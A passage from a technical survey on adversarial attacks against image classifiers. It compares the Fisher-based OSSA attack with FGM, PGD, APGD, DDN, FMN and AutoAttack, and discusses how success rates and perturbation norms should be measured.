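exactly. The divergence is the rise in the loss minus its first-order part. FGM maximises the first-order part, and OSSA maximises a quadratic approximation to the rest. The first-order part grows in proportion to the step length and the quadratic part with its square, so if the gradient is not zero and the two directions differ, FGM raises the loss more than OSSA for a short enough step. OSSA can only overtake it on longer ones.

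### Do the directions coincide when there are many classes?

Networks that use ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces, have logits that are linear in a small region around almost every input. For such networks, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which is the same as $G$. The paper is about saliency maps, which show the pixels that matter most to a prediction, but one of its theorems also applies to Fisher attacks. According to this theorem, as the number of classes grows and the predicted probability approaches 1, $G$ approaches rank one and its leading eigenvector becomes parallel to the loss gradient. If this held in general, OSSA and FGM would be nearly the same attack on confident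 ImageNet predictions.

The proof assumes that all rivals are equally likely, but it also needs a condition on the logit gradients. It replaces the $K$ by $K$ matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p) - \mathbf p\mathbf p^\top$, where $\mathbf p$ is the vector of class probabilities, with a rank-one approximation, and assumes that the error is still negligible after multiplying by the logit gradients on both sides. This assumption can fail. Suppose half of the rivals have $a_j = (1, 2)$ and the other half have $a_j = (1, -2)$, all with the same small probability. The gradient then points along $(1, 0)$. The sum $\sum_j a_j a_j^\top$ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, so the Fisher direction is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the gradient. Adding more classes in the same proportions doesn't change either direction.

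In this example the Fisher direction is also better. If every incorrect class has a logit $m$ below that of the correct class, a step along the gradient must have length $m$ to cause an error, but a step along the Fisher direction needs only $m/2$. The shortest step in any direction that causes an error has length about $0.45m$.

The theorem's conclusion is more plausible when the rivals' logit gradients are largely unrelated. Every $a_j$ contains the same vector, $-\nabla z_y$, which remains after averaging, while the differences among the rivals spread over many directions, none of which dominates. Singla and colleagues tested the approximation on linear models with random weights, which is close to this favourable case. With the predicted probability fixed at 0.9999, the error of the rank-one approximation fell quickly as they increased the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. In a trained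 network, the logits of related classes, such as dog breeds, may respond to the same features, a case the random models do not cover.

Singla and colleagues also compared saliency maps with and without the second-order term on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50. The maps were similar for confident predictions and could differ considerably for uncertain ones. This is weaker evidence about eigenvectors than it seems. With the penalty described in the paper's main text, the second-order map is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of $(\lambda_1 + 20)I - G$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, this changes the relative sizes of the gradient's components by at most 0.5%, whatever the eigenvectors are. $G$ shrinks towards zero as a model becomes certain, so the two maps would agree on very confident predictions even if the Fisher direction were far from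 the gradient. Singla and colleagues leave open what happens with few classes or low confidence, and the theorem does not cover ten-class datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Two linear models with opposite results

A three-class linear model with two inputs is enough to reverse the ranking. Let $m_j = z_y - z_j$ be the margin of rival $j$, the amount by which its logit trails the correct one. If an attack moves along a unit vector $u$, the model makes an error at length

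$$\min_{j:\;a_j^\top u > 0}\; \frac{m_j}{a_j^\top u}$$

The shortest perturbation that reaches rival $j$ points along $a_j$ and has length $m_j/\|a_j\|_2$. The true minimum is the smallest of these lengths over all rivals.

In case A, the directions towards the two rivals are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and both margins are 3. In case B, they are (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), with margins of 2.4 and 0.4. Ignoring limits on the input values, each attack needs the following ℓ2 norm to cause an error:

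| Model | OSSA | FGM | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Case B | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The two rivals in case A each have a probability of about 0.045. The gradient averages their directions and points along (0.83, 0.55), so FGM uses part of its budget moving towards the second rival, which is too far away to matter. The Fisher direction is (1.00, −0.06), almost straight towards the first rival, because that rival has the longer vector. The first rival is also nearer, so OSSA does well.

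Case A also shows that which attack is stronger can depend on step length. At length 0.1, FGM raises the loss from 0.095 to 0.113, while OSSA raises it to 0.110. At length 1, OSSA raises the loss to 0.71 and FGM raises it to 0.56.

In case B, the first rival has the longer vector but is the wrong target. Its probability is 0.05, compared with 0.38 for the second. The second rival contributes almost twice as much to the gradient as the first, 0.19 against 0.10. The squared lengths in $G$ reverse this order, giving 0.10 for the second and 0.21 for the first. OSSA therefore targets the first rival, at distance 1.2, even though the second is only 0.8 away.

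Zhao and colleagues conclude from their experiments that eigenvectors characterise a model's robustness better than gradients do. Case B shows that this does not hold in general, even for linear models. The two cases differ in how the lengths of the rivals' vectors relate to their margins, and the definition of $G$ does not guarantee that a trained network resembles case A more than case B.

An attack that uses the margins directly does at least as well in both cases. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (2015) finds the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction by projecting the input onto the nearest boundary between the predicted class and a rival. The exact version of OSSA computes the gradient of every class, so it can get each $a_j$ by subtraction, read the margins from the forward pass, and take the *DeepFool* step without computing any more gradients.

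### The confidence scale

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves all of a model's decisions unchanged, along with the true minimum perturbation for every input. But it changes the probabilities, and both attacks use these as weights. In case B, this is enough to change the ranking:

| Case B, logits multiplied by | OSSA | FGM | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
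| 1 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

OSSA is slightly better at the smallest scale, FGM is clearly better at the original scale, and there is no visible difference at the largest. As the scale grows, the incorrect class with the smaller margin receives nearly all the probability not assigned to the correct class. Only one $a_j$ then matters, and both attacks follow it, as they would with two classes. In case B, doubling the logits already reduces both norms to about 0.80.

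More confidence does not always help. If we change the first margin in case B from 2.4 to 1.2, that rival is at a distance of 0.60, and OSSA needs 0.60 and FGM 0.69. If we then multiply the logits by 5, both need 0.80, because both head for the rival with the smaller margin, which is no longer the closer one. In case A the margins are equal, so multiplying the logits by 5 leaves the rivals equally likely, and OSSA keeps its advantage.

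The ranking of OSSA and FGM can therefore differ between two networks that make identical decisions. Longer training often makes a network more confident, and calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed accuracy, commonly divides all the logits by a constant. A benchmark that uses each model's logits unadjusted partly measures the effects of training length and calibration.

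An attacker with full access to the model can also rescale the logits before computing a direction. A fair comparison should let each attack try the same few scales and keep its smallest successful perturbation. If OSSA has already computed all the class gradients, it can reuse them and solve only a small eigenvalue problem at each new scale. At very large scales, gradients can round to zero.

### Why the sign of the eigenvector is not an ℓ∞ attack

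FGM adapts easily to an ℓ∞ budget. The first-order rise in the loss, $\nabla L^\top\delta$, is a sum of separate contributions from each pixel value, so the best perturbation moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is FGSM. Wei and colleagues likewise take the sign of the Fisher eigenvector when they generate training examples, but this does not necessarily maximise $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ under an ℓ∞ budget. That expression also contains products of different pixel values, and the eigenvector maximises it only when the budget limits the ℓ2 norm.

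If $G$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $a > b > 0$, its leading eigenvector and that eigenvector's sign vector are both $(1, 0)$. The sign step is then $\delta = (\varepsilon, 0)$, which gives $\delta^\top G\,\delta = a\varepsilon^2$. The perturbation $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ is within the same ℓ∞ budget and gives $(a+b)\varepsilon^2$. If $b$ is close to $a$, taking the sign loses almost half of the attainable value.

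The loss can be much greater in an image. Suppose $G$ has two nonzero eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image, and the first is twice the second, $\lambda_2$. The first eigenvector has equal-sized entries on 100 of the 3,072 pixel values and zeros elsewhere, while the second has equal-sized entries on all of them. The signs of the first eigenvector give $200\lambda_2\varepsilon^2$, and those of the second give $3{,}072\lambda_2\varepsilon^2$, about 15 times as much. If rounding errors give the zero entries random signs, this adds only about $\lambda_2\varepsilon^2$ on average to the first figure. Directions that spread over many pixels have an advantage under an ℓ∞ budget, which is not reflected in the order of the eigenvalues.

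Rescaling the eigenvector until its largest entry equals $\varepsilon$ also keeps it within the budget, but guarantees no more than taking the signs does. With two classes, however, $G$ has rank one, so the signs of $\nabla f$ maximise $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ exactly, and the result is FGSM again.

With more classes, a maximum always lies at a corner of the budget, where every pixel value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down. There are $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker can't try them all. A practical substitute is to start at a random corner and repeat

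$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(G\delta)$$

keeping the old sign wherever an entry of $G\delta$ is zero. Because $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, a step never lowers $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, and it takes one multiplication by $G$, the same as a round of power iteration. The procedure can stop at a corner that is only locally best. In the CIFAR-10 example, it would never leave the signs of the first eigenvector if it started there, so the attacker should try several random corners and choose the overall sign at the end.

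Wei and colleagues train with their sign step at a budget of 8/255 but do not test it as an ℓ∞ attack. They evaluate the trained models with attacks that include an ℓ2 version of AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. The training perturbations can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the test budget. If FGSM beats the signs of the eigenvector in a benchmark, the Fisher objective may not be the reason, because taking signs solves FGSM's ℓ∞ problem exactly but does not solve the Fisher one.

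## The gradient-based baselines and what beating each one shows

Zhao and colleagues compared OSSA with FGM, with a one-step attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and with iterated versions of both. OSSA could beat these baselines for several reasons. The KL divergence may be a better objective than the loss, or the eigenvector may be a better way to maximise that divergence. OSSA may also benefit from computing the gradient of every class, or the baseline may be weak. Better baselines can rule out these explanations one at a time.

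### One gradient step

FGM spends the whole budget on a single step along the input gradient, or along its signs:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\;\;(\ell_2), \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\;\;(\ell_\infty)$$

The attacker then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Either form takes one forward and one backward pass. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the ℓ∞ form, FGSM, to support the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

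As Carlini and Wagner point out, FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation, and other attacks beat it easily. *DeepFool* reports average perturbations 3.5 to 25 times smaller than FGSM's on six networks. The comparison disadvantages FGSM, which had to use one budget for all images and was designed for the ℓ∞ norm but scored by the ℓ2 norm. Even so, DeepFool's advantage is much larger than that of OSSA, whose mean ℓ2 norms were only 2% to 15% smaller than those of ℓ2 FGM.

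Beating FGM shows that the Fisher direction is a better single step than the loss gradient on the models tested. It provides no evidence about attacks that take more than one step.

### Repeated gradient steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the single step with many small ones and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each. PGD does the same, usually from a random starting point:

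$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_t,\,y))\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection onto the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker rescales the gradient to length 1 instead of taking its sign, and the projection shortens $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if $\delta$ is longer than $\varepsilon$.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar. They therefore conjecture that an attack using only gradients of the loss will not find much better maxima than PGD does. This does not rule out better maxima from Fisher attacks, because the Fisher matrix contains the log-probability gradients of all the classes and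 the loss gradient is only one of these. The conjecture also concerns how high the loss can go, and a higher loss does not always mean more errors.

A fair test of an iterated Fisher attack gives PGD the same number of steps. If the Fisher attack still wins, the reason can't be that it recomputed its direction more often. PGD also needs a good step size $\alpha$, since a bad one can make it look much weaker than it is.

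Croce and Hein designed APGD to set the step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed perturbation region. Each update adds three quarters of the new step to one quarter of the previous movement. At preset checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later.

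Croce and Hein tested APGD against six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but it lowered average robust accuracy only to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that was most often the best of the six. When that PGD version maximised a difference of logits instead of cross-entropy, average robust accuracy fell to 50.42%. Changing the objective therefore helped about five times as much as improving the step size. If an evaluator compares a Fisher attack only with cross-entropy PGD, any advantage it shows may come from the weakness of cross-entropy.

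### Three losses

Most gradient attacks now use one of three losses, according to Cinà and colleagues. One is cross-entropy. Another is the logit difference, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$. The third is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Because this is true at every input, the gradient of DLR with respect to the input stays the same too. For a model with three classes, the first of which is correct:

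| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| Logit difference | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scale of the logits can decide whether an attack works. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, while a targeted version with the DLR loss left 41.16%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient had rounded to zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Fisher attacks can fail for the same reason.

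The logit difference is less sensitive to scale than the table suggests. Multiplying the logits by ten makes its gradient ten times longer but does not turn it. PGD discards the length anyway, so apart from rounding it takes the same steps at both scales. What distinguishes DLR in PGD is mainly its denominator, which changes the direction. If the model is still correct, let $N$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits and $D_3$ the gap between the highest and third-highest. Differentiating DLR gives a vector along

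$$a_{\pi_2} - \frac{N}{D_3}\,a_{\pi_3}$$

where $a_j = \nabla z_j - \nabla z_y$ is again the direction towards rival $j$. The attack heads for the rival with the smallest margin and away from the next one. In case B, the linear model on which OSSA did worse than FGM, a single step along the logit-difference gradient causes an error at the true minimum of 0.80. A DLR step needs 0.96, because part of it goes into avoiding the other rival. This second term fades as $N$ approaches zero, so repeated steps correct much of the error.

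On trained networks, DLR was a safer choice than the logit difference. Croce and Hein found that, depending on the model, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better. Under the ℓ2 norm, the natural norm for Fisher attacks, the three losses differed only marginally. DLR needs at least three classes, so two-class models require another loss.

### The same objective without the eigenvector

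OSSA and FGM differ both in what they maximise and in how they maximise it. An evaluator can separate the two by running PGD on the KL divergence itself. With $D(\delta)$ again the divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at $x+\delta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta D = \sum_k \bigl[p_k(x+\delta) - p_k(x)\bigr]\,\nabla z_k(x+\delta)$$

One forward and one backward pass compute this sum, whatever the number of classes. The gradient is zero at $\delta = 0$, where the two predictions are equal, so the attack has to start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$. Because the divergence does not depend on the label, the attack may move towards a point where the model is more confident in the correct class. The evaluator should therefore run the attack once from $\delta_0$ and once from $-\delta_0$, and keep the result with the higher loss.

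If PGD on the divergence beats PGD on cross-entropy with the same settings, the divergence is a useful objective in itself. If the Fisher attack also beats PGD on the divergence, the eigenvector computation adds a further benefit. If it doesn't, the evaluator can get the benefit of the divergence without a Fisher matrix. OSSA is unlikely to reach a higher divergence than a well-run PGD, since the Fisher direction maximises only a quadratic approximation to the divergence, but OSSA might still cause more errors.

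Iterated OSSA measures change from the current prediction, while $D$ measures it from the clean one. An evaluator can also remove this difference by using the current prediction as PGD's reference, and can run PGD with each reference to see whether the choice matters.

Near the clean input, PGD on the divergence does much of what OSSA does. For a very small $\delta$, the gradient above is approximately $G\delta$, so following it amounts to one round of power iteration. In the toy model used earlier to illustrate OSSA, the gradient at (0.01, 0), rescaled to length 1, is (0.87, −0.50), which is also what one round of power iteration gives from (1, 0).

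### Virtual adversarial training

Three years before OSSA, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) built a training method on this approximation in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They wanted a model's predictions to change little near each training example. For each example $x$, the method searches for the perturbation $r$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ that maximises the KL divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $x+r$, and adds that divergence to the training loss as a penalty. Finding this perturbation requires no label, which is why they call it virtually adversarial and why the method also works on unlabelled data.

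As in OSSA, a second-order approximation turns this into an eigenvector problem. The matrix is $H$, the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the divergence at $r=0$, and Miyato and colleagues find its leading eigenvector by power iteration. They need neither $H$ itself nor the separate class gradients, because they can estimate the product of $H$ with a unit vector $d$ from a single gradient taken a small distance $\xi$ along $d$:

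$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_r D(r)\Big|_{r=\xi d}$$

The Fisher matrix $G$ in OSSA equals the matrix $H$ in Miyato's paper wherever the model is twice differentiable, although Zhao and colleagues state that it "is not the same". Both papers start from the divergence of the perturbed prediction from the clean one, with the two distributions in the same order. Miyato defines $H$ as the Hessian of that divergence at zero, and the derivation of OSSA's objective showed that this Hessian is $G$. Zhao and colleagues add that they take the expectation over the model's predicted distribution, but Miyato's divergence also takes it over that distribution. Later in the same section, they describe the Fisher matrix as exactly the Hessian of the divergence, which matches Miyato's definition.

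A worked example in Miyato's paper confirms this. For logistic regression with weight vector $\theta$ and predicted probability $p$, the largest divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$. Setting $\nabla f = \theta$ in the two-class formula for the Fisher matrix gives a largest eigenvalue of $p(1-p)\|\theta\|_2^2$, and therefore the same divergence.

The exact directions therefore coincide up to sign (if several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, either method may return any combination of them). In practice, the two algorithms can return different vectors for three reasons:

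- OSSA multiplies by $G$ using the gradient of each class, or a random sample of classes. Miyato and colleagues use a finite difference, whose accuracy depends on $\xi$.
- OSSA iterates until the vector stops changing, while Miyato and colleagues usually stop after one round.
- OSSA uses the label to choose a sign, and virtual adversarial training has no label to use.

One round is often too few for an attack. Suppose $G$ has two nonzero eigenvalues in the ratio 2 to 1 and the random start has equal components along both eigenvectors. After one round, the vector is still 27 degrees from the leading eigenvector, though it gives 90% of the maximum of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. After three rounds, it gives 99%. Miyato and colleagues were surprised that extra rounds made little difference on two synthetic datasets, but these datasets had only two classes, for which one round is enough.

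The finite difference also takes much less computation when there are many classes. On ImageNet, ten rounds take 20 passes plus one for the clean prediction, while the exact class gradients take 1,000 backward passes. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) say in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that computing the whole training penalty's gradient takes at most two forward and two backward passes.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of attacks and defences, already includes the method, though its documentation warns that the method is meant for smoother training, not misclassification. As implemented, the method adds $\varepsilon d$ to the image. With more iterations and a sign chosen to raise the loss, it becomes OSSA computed in another way. An evaluator can use it to check an OSSA implementation, but should not count it as an independent baseline. Both solve the same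 problem, so any substantial difference between their results has a numerical cause.

### Access to every class

An exact Fisher attack uses the gradient of every class separately, while FGM and untargeted PGD on cross-entropy use only a weighted average of these gradients. This extra information alone might explain a Fisher attack's win over them. The right control is a gradient attack that also handles each incorrect class separately.

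*DeepFool* does this at every step. It takes the step that would reach the nearest rival's boundary if the logits were linear. For a rival $j$ with margin $m_j$, this is

$$r = \frac{m_j}{\|a_j\|_2^2}\,a_j$$

The real boundary is curved, so *DeepFool* recomputes all the gradients at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that the input crosses the boundary. For an ℓ∞ attack, it ranks the rival classes by $m_j/\|a_j\|_1$ and moves the input by this ratio times the signs of $a_j$. The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Its first step uses the same class gradients as exact OSSA, which makes *DeepFool* an unusually direct comparison for a one-step Fisher attack.

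A stronger control is multi-target APGD. The evaluator picks several wrong classes, usually the nine with the highest logits, and runs APGD towards each in turn. For a target $t$, the loss is

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator has to differ from that of ordinary DLR. If the target were the third-highest class and the model were still correct, dividing by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ would make the loss −1 everywhere nearby, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator avoids this but requires at least four classes.

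Targeting can make an attack much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 model that classified 90.25% of clean images correctly, APGD left 71.40% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.40% with untargeted DLR and 37.54% with nine targets. Across the models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version did better in 35 of 36 cases. It used nine runs against the untargeted version's five restarts, but the extra runs seem unlikely to explain the 12-point gap on the CIFAR-10 model. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did slightly better, so a benchmark that includes MNIST should run both.

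If a Fisher attack beats multi-target APGD, access to separate class gradients does not fully explain its advantage, because multi-target APGD uses them too. Nine targets cover every incorrect class on ten-class datasets. On ImageNet, they leave out 990 classes that the exact Fisher matrix includes, though these classes normally have little weight in it.

### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

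The binary search behind Zhao and colleagues' average distances changes only the length of a perturbation. Dedicated minimum-norm attacks change its direction as well.

The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem into a single sum. For an untargeted ℓ2 attack, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\bigl(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\bigr)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how confident the wrong prediction must be and is often zero. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the model towards an error. To keep pixel values valid, the attacker writes the perturbed image as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises $w$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack never causes an error, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they ran 20 rounds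 of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

In that comparison of seven objectives, cross-entropy gave the worst results, with perturbations about three times as large as those from the best objective. Part of the reason is that the attack minimizes the sum of the perturbation size and the objective weighted by a constant $c$. The cross-entropy gradient averaged $2^{-20}$ around the clean image but $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large later on.

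Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, removed the constant altogether. On MNIST, the best $c$ had ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ depending on the image. Their attack, DDN, alternates between two updates:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the cross-entropy gradient, rescaled to length 1.
2. Multiply the allowed norm by $1-\gamma$ if the current image already fools the model and by $1+\gamma$ if not, then rescale the perturbation to exactly that norm.

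Near the boundary, DDN alternates between success and failure, and each pair of updates multiplies the perturbation's norm by $1-\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the norm shrinks by 0.25% per pair, so the search becomes finer. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN found slightly smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack in less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN achieved this with cross-entropy, which suggests that this loss weakens an attack much less once the attacker discards the length of the gradient.

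FMN, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (ℓ0 counts the changed values). As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, the attack starts with no perturbation and an infinite budget. One step uses the logit difference to move the perturbation towards an error, and another reduces the budget as long as the image fools the model. The first is an ordinary PGD step whose size decreases along a cosine curve. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule adjustable, so a benchmark should report which settings it used for FMN. The original paper claims that FMN finds consistently smaller perturbations than other attacks for ℓ0 and ℓ1, but only that it rivals them for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

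DDN is probably the most informative of these baselines for a claim about average ℓ2 norms, because it is fast and was designed for that norm. A Fisher attack that beats FGM but loses to DDN has a better first step than FGM, but DDN comes closer to the smallest perturbation.

### AutoAttack and claims about the state of the art

A claim that a new attack is the strongest available has to survive comparison with the best existing ones together. AutoAttack is the usual package for fixed budgets. Its standard form for deterministic models contains four attacks:

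| Attack | Type | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Fixed-budget, untargeted | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Fixed-budget | Nine targets, 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | Minimum-norm | Nine targets, 100 iterations each |
| Square | Black-box | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it. It follows gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and sometimes works on models whose loss gradients are useless.

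*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It adds square patches of colour at random positions and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. The perturbation is always near the limit of the budget. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it still works under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are misleading but its decisions remain easy to change.

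One CIFAR-10 defence, with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, shows why the mixture helps. FAB failed on every image, targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, so another attack succeeded on some images where Square failed. Across all the deterministic models in the main tests, targeted APGD was always within 12 points of the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

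Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. Doldo and colleagues still used it as a reference in 2025, as did Wei and colleagues in 2026, while Scionis and colleagues assembled their own ensembles in 2026. A claim of state-of-the-art strength should now include comparisons with AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets and, for minimum-norm attacks, with the leading attacks on a current benchmark such as AttackBench.

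On all six models that Croce and Hein tested for ℓ2 robustness, the full AutoAttack ensemble left the same robust accuracy as targeted APGD alone. The ensemble's other three attacks, cross-entropy APGD, FAB and Square, did not fool the models on any additional images.

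## Success rates, perturbation norms and curves as measures of strength

Most measures of attack strength summarise the same data. For each test input $x$, the distance $d_a(x)$ is the norm of the smallest successful perturbation that attack $a$ found. It is zero if the model gets the unperturbed input wrong, and infinite if the attack never succeeds. The measures combine these distances in different ways, so they can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

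### Success rate at a budget

The success rate is the share of the $N$ test inputs whose distance is within the budget:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d_a(x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

The one-step attacks OSSA and FGM use the whole perturbation budget, so they can succeed at one length and fail at a greater one if the straight line from the image enters the region of a wrong class and leaves it again. An image that the attack breaks at length 0.5 still counts as broken at a budget of 0.6, but an evaluator who tries only length 0.6 can miss it. A binary search can miss it too, because it assumes that success at one length implies success at all greater lengths. Trying a range of lengths is safer.

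The choice of budget can decide which attack looks stronger, as these invented distances for five images show:

| Attack | Distances | Success at 0.4 | Success at 0.8 | Success at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Q | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

P is stronger at a budget of 0.4, Q is stronger at 0.8, and they tie at 1.2. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn about this sensitivity to the budget in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. OSSA did better in linear case A and FGM did better in linear case B, so their ranking could also reverse with the budget if a network resembled case A on some images and case B on others.

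Attacks on undefended networks often tie in success rate at small budgets. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues report a fooling rate of 100% for both OSSA and FGM, so the two differ only in mean perturbation norm, 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. A success rate is most informative at budgets where at least one attack still fails on many images.

### Inputs the model already gets wrong

Papers disagree about whether a success rate should include inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack. Let $c$ be the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and let $s$ be the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack breaks. The success rate over all inputs is then

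$$(1-c) + c\,s$$

If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80, the attack's success rate is 75% over the correctly classified images and 80% over all 100, because the second rate includes the 20 images the model already misclassified. An attack that does nothing would have success rates of 0% and 20%.

Cinà and colleagues calculate success rates over all inputs in AttackBench. One library's version of APGD ran a single forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. It still had a success rate of 5.2% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 61% on a network with a certified defence, presumably because the networks already misclassified those images.

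On a single model and a single set of images, both counts rank attacks in the same order, because $c$ is the same for every attack. They can disagree when the models differ. Wei and colleagues, who count only correctly classified inputs, trained one ResNet-18 on Fisher perturbations (SCP) and another on perturbations that raise cross-entropy and KL divergence together (SPP). They then ran AutoAttack on both:

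| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate, correct inputs only | Success rate, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 14.35% | 29.85% |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 14.78% | 29.53% |

SPP looks more robust in the fourth column because SCP loses a larger share of its correct predictions. But SCP had more correct predictions to begin with, so it looks more robust in the fifth column, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

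Whether a success rate includes the model's own errors also affects averages over several models. Including them multiplies the gap between two attacks by the model's clean accuracy $c$, so inaccurate models contribute less to the average difference. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they include these errors. A benchmark can avoid the ambiguity by reporting clean accuracy next to every success rate.

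### Mean and median norms

Papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report a mean or median distance. A mean that leaves out failures can be misleading, because the means for two attacks may then cover different images. Suppose attack A breaks 8 of 10 images, all at norm 1.0, and attack B breaks the same 8 at norm 0.9 and the other 2 at norm 2.5. B is better on every image, but A looks stronger because its mean is 1.00, which excludes the two hard images, while B's is 1.22.

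There are two remedies. The evaluator can compare the attacks only on images that both broke, which gives means of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, and report the failures separately. The evaluator can also count every failure at a common upper limit. With a limit of 3.0, A's mean rises to 1.40 and B's stays at 1.22. The second remedy uses all the images, but the size of the gap between the two means depends on the limit.

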